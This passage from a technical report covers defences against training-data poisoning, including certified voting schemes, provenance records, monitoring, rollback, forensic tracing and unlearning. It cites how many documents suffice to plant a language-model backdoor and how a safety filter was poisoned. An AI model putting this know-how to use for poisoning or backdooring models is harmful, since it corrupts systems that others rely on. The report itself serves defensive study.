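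A rough calculation shows what this achieves. Suppose a small share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned, and each poisoned gradient lies a distance $d$ from the average in the same direction. Together they move the average gradient by about $\varepsilon d$ and add about $\varepsilon d^2$ to the variance. If the clean gradients have a variance of $\sigma^2$, poison that adds much more than this will stand out. Hidden poison therefore needs $\varepsilon d^2\lesssim\sigma^2$, which limits its total pull to

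$$\varepsilon d\lesssim\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

At 3% poison, the limit is about $0.17\sigma$, whereas there is no limit without a filter. Concentrating the poison helps an attacker against a nearest-neighbour filter but makes the poison easier for Sever to find, because all the poisoned examples pull in the same direction.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) notes that Sever provably produces a model close to one trained on clean data, but only under assumptions about the distribution of the clean data. If clean gradients vary widely, $\sigma$ is large and the poison is harder to detect. The guarantee also applies to the model as a whole, so it doesn't protect any particular customer's input.

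### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi designed Deep Partition Aggregation to give a guarantee for each prediction. A developer splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on every input. A poisoned example can enter only one part, so it can change only one vote.

To keep this true, a hash function assigns each example to a part based only on its content. If the developer instead assigned examples to the parts in turn, inserting one at the beginning would move all the others and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

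Suppose 250 models vote on a message, 160 for "legitimate" and 90 for "spam". The guarantee assumes the worst, that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model. Each added example can then take one vote from "legitimate" and give it to "spam", which reduces the lead by two. After 35 added examples, the vote is at worst 125 to 125. If ties go to "legitimate", the verdict can't change. A 36th could make it 124 to 126. In general, the number of examples that an attacker can safely add or remove is

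$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $t$ is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it doesn't. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in a different part, so the same vote withstands only 17 alterations.

This table shows results from Levine and Feizi. The "tolerated" column gives the largest number of examples that can be added or removed while the method still guarantees a correct answer on half the test images.

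| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy of the vote | Clean accuracy of one model | Tolerated | Share of training examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 | 0.85% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 20 | 0.05% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 35.64% | 4 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 | 0.02% |
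| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | 23.20% | None | None |

More models allow a larger lead, but each one learns from less data. Handwritten digits are easy enough that 20 examples can be enough to train a useful model. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 worsens both the accuracy and the guarantee. Even the best guarantee on CIFAR-10 covers far less poison than the 2.9% used in the attacks on neural networks described earlier. For comparison, an ordinary ResNet-18 is about 95% accurate on that dataset.

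The method does much better if the developer trusts the images and worries only about their labels. Every model can then learn visual features from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.02% accurate and, for at least half the test images, tolerated 392 flipped training labels.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the original method on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with each photograph reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. A single model was 52.53% accurate, a vote of three models was 35.92% accurate, and a vote of 16 was 18.29% accurate. Even if all 16 models agree, the guarantee covers at most eight added photographs.

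Computing time was a smaller problem. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the smaller parts, so training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large model. Classifying 50,000 photographs took longer, at 78 seconds instead of 14.

Voting can stop more poison in practice than it is guaranteed to. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor triggered by a single black pixel, using 1,281 poisoned photographs, or 0.1% of the training examples. It worked on 67% of triggered images against one model, but on only 0.35% against 16 models voting together. The backdoor seems to need more poisoned examples than the roughly 80 that each of the 16 saw. A more conspicuous trigger, a large black square, needed fewer. With 128 poisoned photographs, voting lowered its success rate only from 95% to 83.5%.

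Splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned examples each model is trained on, but not their share. If 3% of the whole training set is poisoned, so is about 3% of each part. The damage from broad availability attacks depends mainly on this share, so voting should help much less against them, unless the attack is small enough for the guarantee to cover it.

### Improving the vote

Later methods build on the same idea. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves a guarantee for models trained on random, possibly overlapping samples of the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) assigns each example to several models in a fixed pattern, so that every model has more training data.

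*Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round, in which all the models choose between the two leading classes. Suppose 250 models give 100 votes to "cat", 80 to "dog" and 70 to other animals. In a single round, the lead of 20 withstands 10 added examples. If 50 of the other 70 models prefer "cat" to "dog", "cat" wins the second round 150 to 100, and that lead withstands 25 added examples. The full guarantee may be smaller, because the attacker could instead try to change which classes reach the second round.

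All these methods depend on poisoned examples being scarce. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, says that majority votes in general rely on this assumption. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can add thousands of examples to a public dataset.

### Counting the harm to all predictions at once

A guarantee for one prediction assumes that the attacker directs all the poison at that prediction. An attacker who wants an outage has to use the same poisoned training set against every user, so counting all the individually vulnerable predictions can overstate the damage.

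For example, five models, A to E, might classify three messages by majority vote. Models A, B and C classify message 1 correctly, C, D and E classify message 2 correctly, and A, B and D classify message 3 correctly. Each majority is three to two, so no verdict is safe when judged separately, because an attacker can change it by corrupting one model in its majority. But no model is in all three majorities, so corrupting one model can change at most two verdicts.

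Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate the largest number of predictions that an attacker could change at once. With 50 models on CIFAR-10 and five added training images, guarantees calculated separately for each prediction leave 2,732 of 10,000 predictions open to change. The joint calculation reduces this to 2,146. With ten added images, the figures are 4,680 and 4,088. The exact calculation is too slow at this size, so Chen and colleagues split the test images into groups and add up the worst case for each. The true worst case may be lower than this total.

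The correction shrinks as the attacker adds more poison, and the method remains weak on CIFAR-10 even with it. After ten added images, the vote is guaranteed to be right on about 51% of the test images instead of 47%. Still, the joint figure is the relevant one for an operator worried about an outage.

Chen and colleagues also show that the guarantee depends on how the training data is split. If the 50 models learn from random samples, one example may appear in several samples, and five well-chosen changes to the training set are enough to remove the guarantee entirely. Using a hash function to choose the samples restores it with almost no loss of accuracy.

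### Limiting each contributor's influence

The voting guarantee covers a limited number of poisoned examples, but one person can submit many. A developer who knows where the examples came from could instead assign all of each contributor's examples to the same model. The verdict in the 160 to 90 vote would then withstand 35 hostile accounts, however many messages each one sent. Wang and Feizi mention a related method, Temporal Aggregation, which splits the data by when the developer collected it. A short burst of poison then reaches only a few models, so the method would suit a filter that retrains every week.

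A cap on examples per contributor takes fewer resources, but an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. In the earlier newsletter example, a cap of one report per account would have changed nothing. Caps work only if convincing accounts are expensive or slow to create. A rule that ignores new accounts also excludes honest newcomers.

These measures all need provenance records, which show who supplied each example, when, and through which source. A developer can use the records to limit the share of data from any one source, hold back data from unknown sources, and find everything else that a suspicious contributor supplied. The records don't show whether an example is poisoned.

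In federated learning, the server can limit each participant's influence by capping the norm of its update. If the cap is $C$ and a share $\alpha$ of the participants in a round is hostile, they can move the average update by at most $2\alpha C$ from where it would have been had they sent honest updates under the same cap. With one hostile phone in 100 and a cap of 0.2, the average moves by at most 0.004. The cap applies to each round separately, so a persistent attacker can still do some damage over thousands of rounds.

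Fang and colleagues showed that the trimmed mean and the median, like outlier filters, can fail against an attacker who knows how they work. Both are therefore most useful where hostile devices are rare.

Developers can train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Chen and colleagues object that this often makes the model less accurate.

### What is practical for a language model

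The certified results above all come from classifiers and would be very hard to extend to pre-training. Guaranteeing resistance to the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues would take a vote of at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. The largest model in that study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models would leave each with 520 million, enough for 26 million parameters at the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The models would also have to vote on every token they generated.

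RONI is just as impractical for single documents, since a developer can't retrain a large model for each of a billion web pages. Checking whole sources is more realistic. A developer could train two small models, one with and one without a particular site's pages, and compare them. This might reveal a source that lowers general quality, though probably not one that introduces a backdoor.

Filtering takes little enough computation to use on all the training data. A filter that scored documents for fluency would probably reject the long runs of random tokens in Souly and colleagues' poison. But the false vaccine articles in the medical experiment were fluent, and so were the polite refusals that trained a chatbot to turn down harmless requests. Discarding whatever the model fits worst, as TRIM does, would also remove text in rare languages and on specialised subjects, while keeping any poison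 that reads smoothly.

Removing duplicates and limiting the number of pages from each site both reduce the influence of a single author. With a limit of ten pages per site, someone who wanted 250 documents in the training set would need 25 sites. This makes the attack more expensive, though perhaps not by much, since Carlini and colleagues found that expired domains were cheap.

Fine-tuning gives the developer more options, because the datasets are small enough to trace and to read in part. Voting might even work for a safety filter. In the attack on Llama Guard 4, poisoning 1% of the 6,000 training examples took 18 captured prompts. If the developer put all the variations on each prompt in the same model's training data, those 18 prompts could corrupt at most 18 models. A unanimous vote of 36 models would withstand them, and each model would have about 167 examples to learn from. Running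 36 copies of a 12-billion-parameter filter would be too expensive for most services, so the models would need to share one pre-trained network and differ only in a small final classifier. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would give no protection if the shared network were poisoned.

AI companies already filter their training data, but this is weak evidence that they can resist deliberate poisoning, because a filter built to remove spam and badly written pages may let a well-written false article through. A developer could test its filter by adding harmless marked documents, written in the style of known attacks, to the raw web data and counting how many reach the training set.

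## Would the operator notice, and how is the service restored?

An operator would probably notice a large, sudden loss of accuracy and could usually reverse it by going back to the previous model. Damage that builds up slowly or affects only a few customers is harder to notice, and removing its cause can require retraining the model.

As noted earlier, Vassilev and colleagues expect standard measures such as accuracy to reveal availability poisoning. For big drops, the arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model is normally 95% accurate, and the operator tests it on 10,000 held-out inputs with labels that the operator trusts. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the score, is

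$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0022,$$

or 0.22 percentage points. A fall of 2 points is about nine times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The fall of almost 14 points that Gradient Canceling caused in ResNet-18 would be unmistakable.

### What the score can miss

Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 75% for a group that sends 1% of the inputs. The model gets 20 more of the group's 100 test inputs wrong, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points, less than one standard error. Standard benchmarks missed the vaccine misinformation in the medical experiment for much the same reason. A separate score for the group would show the damage clearly, because the fall is 20 points and the standard error on 100 inputs is about 2.2 points.

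The operator can only test groups it has thought of. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the operator tests 200 groups and each healthy group has a 1 in 20 chance of crossing the alarm threshold, about ten healthy groups would look damaged at every release.

Poisoned test labels can make the damage look like an improvement. For example, newsletters might make up 2% of a service's mail, and an attacker's accounts might report all of them as spam. If the operator draws both training and test labels from those reports, a clean filter that delivers the newsletters would score 93% instead of its true 95%, while a poisoned filter that blocks them would score 95% instead of its true 93%. The operator would then release the poisoned filter. To avoid this, staff could label a few thousand test messages themselves and keep them away from the system that collects user reports.

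A test that compares each model only with the one before it can miss slow damage. If an operator retrains daily and investigates any fall of more than 1 point, an attack that lowers the score by 0.1 points a day will lower it by 3 points in a month without triggering an investigation. Comparing every new model with the same model from several months ago would reveal the trend. The test inputs also need refreshing, because a model that does well on last year's spam can do badly on this year's.

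The true labels often arrive late or never. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer sees a statement, and someone whose mail a filter has hidden may not know to complain. If labels take 30 days to arrive, a service that retrains daily will have released 30 more models by then.

In the meantime, the operator can watch figures that need no labels, such as the share of messages the filter blocks. For example, a service might receive a million legitimate messages and a million spam messages a day and catch 98% of the spam. If its false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, the blocked share rises from about 49% to 51.5%. That increase is far too large to be sampling error, but ordinary changes in the amount of spam could easily hide it.

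### Attack, drift, fault or collapse

Accuracy can fall without an attack. The inputs may have changed, which engineers call drift, or a fault in the software that prepares the data may have damaged the training set.

To tell drift from a bad training run, the operator can test the old and new models on a recent sample that staff have labelled. If the old model has also become less accurate, the inputs have probably changed. If the old model still does well and the new one doesn't, something went wrong in the new training run. Both problems can occur at once, and an attacker might wait for a period of rapid change to hide the poisoning.

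A software fault can be hard to distinguish from poison, because an update that swaps two label codes produces the same data as a label-flipping attack. The operator can process the same raw data with the software version from before the update and train again. If the problem disappears, the update caused it. The pattern of bad examples also helps, because a fault tends to affect everything that passed through one processing step, while poison is more likely to come from particular accounts, websites or uploads.

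Generative models can also deteriorate because they learn from text or images that earlier models produced. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call this model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If a phrase occurs in one of every 10,000 documents and a model writes 10,000 documents for the next model's training set, there is a 37% chance that none contains the phrase. If none does, the next model can't learn the phrase from that set, and neither can any later model that trains only on its predecessor's output.

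Xie and Hu list several signs of collapse to monitor: the most common tokens become more probable, the output contains fewer distinct phrases, and performance on rare subjects declines early. Poison aimed at one subject could also cause the last sign, but collapse should affect many rare subjects together and get worse with each generation. Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally irreversible, which seems too pessimistic if the developer has kept an earlier model and the original human data. They also report that adding real data in each generation reduces the problem.

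The operator doesn't have to identify the cause before acting. Withdrawing the new model is a sensible first step in all these cases except drift, where the old model may be no better.

### Staged release and rollback

Comparing the old and new models on each test input is more sensitive than comparing their overall scores. The 0.2-point fall above means 20 extra errors in 10,000. Suppose exactly one model is right on 60 of those inputs, the old one on 40 and the new one on 20. If neither model were better, the difference would typically be about 8, so a difference of 20 is worth investigating. If exactly one model were right on 400 inputs, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 20.

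A gradual rollout limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. If the operator first gives the poisoned filter to a random 1% of customers, the filter handles about 10,000 legitimate messages a day and wrongly blocks 500 of them, compared with 10 for a healthy filter. A full release would wrongly block 50,000 a day. The trial has to last long enough for complaints to arrive, and it would probably miss an attack on a single message, such as the contractor's bid in the focused attack on SpamBayes.

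If the fault appears after release, the operator can roll back, which means returning an earlier model to service. This may take only minutes if the operator has kept that model and the software that runs it, but after a slow attack the last undamaged model may be months old. The operator must also stop training on the suspect data, or the next retraining will bring the fault back.

Freezing a model also weakens a service that has to keep up with new threats. The service above receives a million spam messages a day and catches 98% of them, so 20,000 get through. If the catch rate fell by one point for every week without an update, 60,000 would get through each day after four weeks. A frozen filter might be almost as useful as a poisoned one to the spammers who, by Google's account, tried to mislead Gmail's filter. An operator can reduce the damage by continuing to train on trusted sources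 and writing rules by hand for the worst new campaigns.

### Official advice on training data

Rollback and investigation both depend on records that the operator made before the attack. On 22 May 2025, US security agencies and international partners published *AI Data Security*, an information sheet on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, encourages federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and others to review the sheet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) lists agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among the partners.

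The sheet covers weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. Treating drift alongside attacks makes sense because an operator who sees accuracy fall has to consider both. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* reports that the sheet's ten broad steps begin with checking that data sources are trustworthy and that nobody has altered the data. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) advises organisations to update their incident response plans and audit existing AI projects in light of the sheet. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, published two months earlier, is also voluntary.

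### Finding the data responsible

An operator with good records can start by retraining without the latest data, then without one source at a time. If a single batch out of 1,024 is poisoned, repeatedly halving the set of batches that could contain the poison finds it in ten retrainings. This works less well if the poison is spread over many batches, because removing half of it may not stop the damage.

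Some of the researchers who later built Nightshade designed a method that starts from one wrong answer. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, estimate how each training example influenced the model's parameters and sort the examples into two groups with different influence. They then fine-tune the model to remove the influence of one group. Let $F$ be the poisoned model, $F^-$ the model after this step, $x_a$ the input that produced the wrong answer and $y_a$ that answer. The group is innocent if

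$$\ell\big(F^-(x_a),\,y_a\big)\le \ell\big(F(x_a),\,y_a\big).$$

A low loss here means the model is confident in the wrong answer. If the model remains at least as confident without the group, the group didn't cause the error. The method then discards that group, splits the remaining examples again, and stops when it can't find another group to discard.

In tests on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. With a backdoor in 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it would find about 4,945 of the 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. The CIFAR-10 search took 11 minutes. A similar search through ImageNet's 1.28 million images took under two and a half hours, while an older statistical method hadn't finished after 15 days on four processors.

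All these attacks were backdoors or targeted attacks, so the results don't show how well the method would trace a general loss of accuracy. After such a loss, an operator would have thousands of wrong answers to start from, including some that the clean model would also have given. The method correctly ruled out poisoned training data as the cause in every test where the error was an ordinary mistake or came from a manipulated input. It may also be weaker on realistic data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that it performs worse when some classes have many more examples than others, as fraud and malware datasets often do.

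Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could create an error to incriminate an innocent data supplier. They want reliable records of where the data came from, and they want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

Tracing is less developed for language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests several methods on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but has to plant known bad examples in the training data because nobody knows which examples in a real dataset caused a given output. Methods can also give different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the accusation they want to make.

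### What retraining costs

Once the operator has found the poison, the surest remedy is to delete it and retrain from scratch. A filter such as SpamBayes does not need retraining, because it stores counts of words. The operator can subtract the attack messages from the counts and get exactly the filter that training without them would have produced. In the earlier example, subtracting the 101 attack messages lowers the rare word's score from 0.83 back to 0.05. Retraining on 10,000 messages would also be quick.

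The 520-billion-parameter language model mentioned at the start of this report is at the other extreme. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With 11 trillion tokens, that comes to about $3.4\times10^{25}$ operations. If 10,000 processors each performed $4\times10^{14}$ a second, the job would take about 99 days, and at $2 per processor-hour it would cost about $48 million. (The speed and price are illustrative.)

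A developer can often avoid most of that cost. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the developer only has to repeat the fine-tuning. If it entered late in pre-training, the developer can resume from a copy of the model saved before then, though this doesn't help if the poison was scattered throughout the data. If a denial-of-service backdoor has a known trigger, the developer can restore the service by removing the trigger from incoming text while looking for a permanent repair.

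### Removing poison without retraining

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model with much less computation than retraining. Researchers developed it largely for privacy, so that a company could delete a person's data from a model on request, but it could also remove the influence of poisoned data.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods. They told each method exactly which examples were poisoned and let it use up to 10% of the computation of the original training. No method removed every kind of poison. But the simplest, which just continues training on the clean examples, did well against poison meant to lower accuracy in general. These are its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the full 10% of computation:

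| Poisoned share of training examples | Accuracy of poisoned model | After further training on clean examples | After retraining without the poison |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5% | 81.67% | 87.71% | 89.24% |
| 2% | 77.20% | 87.57% | 89.24% |
| 2.5% | 69.62% | 86.69% | 89.24% |

Further training recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. The paper's title is therefore too pessimistic about the kind of poisoning most likely to disrupt a whole service, and its text acknowledges that this method can relieve such attacks on image classifiers. Other methods reduced accuracy further. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps on the poisoned examples, left the model no more accurate than random guessing. Retraining only the last layers from scratch gave an accuracy of 43% to 51%.

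Further training probably works because the attack, Gradient Canceling, relies on poisoned data to balance the clean data's pull on the parameters. Without the poison, training on clean data moves the parameters away from their harmful position.

A backdoor barely affects performance on clean data, so training on those data does little to correct it. Pawelczyk and colleagues similarly suggest that the methods fail because poison moves the parameters a long way, and in directions that training on clean examples doesn't reverse. Their evidence comes from simple linear models. In the main experiments, none of the methods fully removed targeted poison from ResNet-18 or a backdoor from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older language model.

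Later work has mostly accepted the result. *Position* (2026), a paper about the use of the term "unlearning" for language models, cites it and argues that poison is a demanding test because its effects are indirect, so a model must do more than stop reproducing the deleted text. *MUBox* (2025) reports somewhat more encouraging results. Some methods worked in its tests on flipped labels and backdoors, but success varied greatly with the attack and the amount of poison.

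### When the operator finds only part of the poison

Those tests assume the operator has identified every poisoned example. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) says existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the operator has found less than 80% of the bad data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) tested methods against two simple manipulations, a backdoor and labels swapped between two classes, when only part of the manipulated data had been identified. No method succeeded against both.

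Retraining isn't a complete remedy here either, because the new model learns from any poison left in the data. How much this matters depends on the attack. For an attack on general accuracy, removing 80% of the poison leaves 20% of the damage if damage is proportional to the poisoned share of the data, or 4% if it grows with the square of that share. But if an attacker planted 500 documents to create a gibberish backdoor and the operator removed half, 250 would remain, and Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough.

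Unlearning can do better than retraining when the operator has found only some of the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) adapts a method that weakens the parameters most important to the known poison. The method removed 93.72% of the poison's effect on average, compared with 40.68% for full retraining, and lowered accuracy by 1.41%. It probably works because poisoned examples with the same trigger rely on many of the same parameters, so weakening those also disables examples the operator hasn't found. Poisoned examples that degrade a model in many different ways may share fewer parameters.

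### Removal requests as a way to attack

Attackers can also exploit a service that deletes data from its model on request. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) describes an attacker who asks to remove examples that were never in the training set. When the attacker knew the model's details, the resulting updates reduced accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. An operator could reject crude versions of this attack by checking each request against the training records, which is another reason to keep them.

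That check would not stop the attack described in *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues. The attacker contributes poison along with other examples that cancel its effect, so the model behaves normally at first. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the cancelling examples. The request is genuine, and even retraining from scratch without those examples would activate the poison. *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, describes poisoned examples that slow down unlearning, so the operator loses much of the time that unlearning was meant to save.
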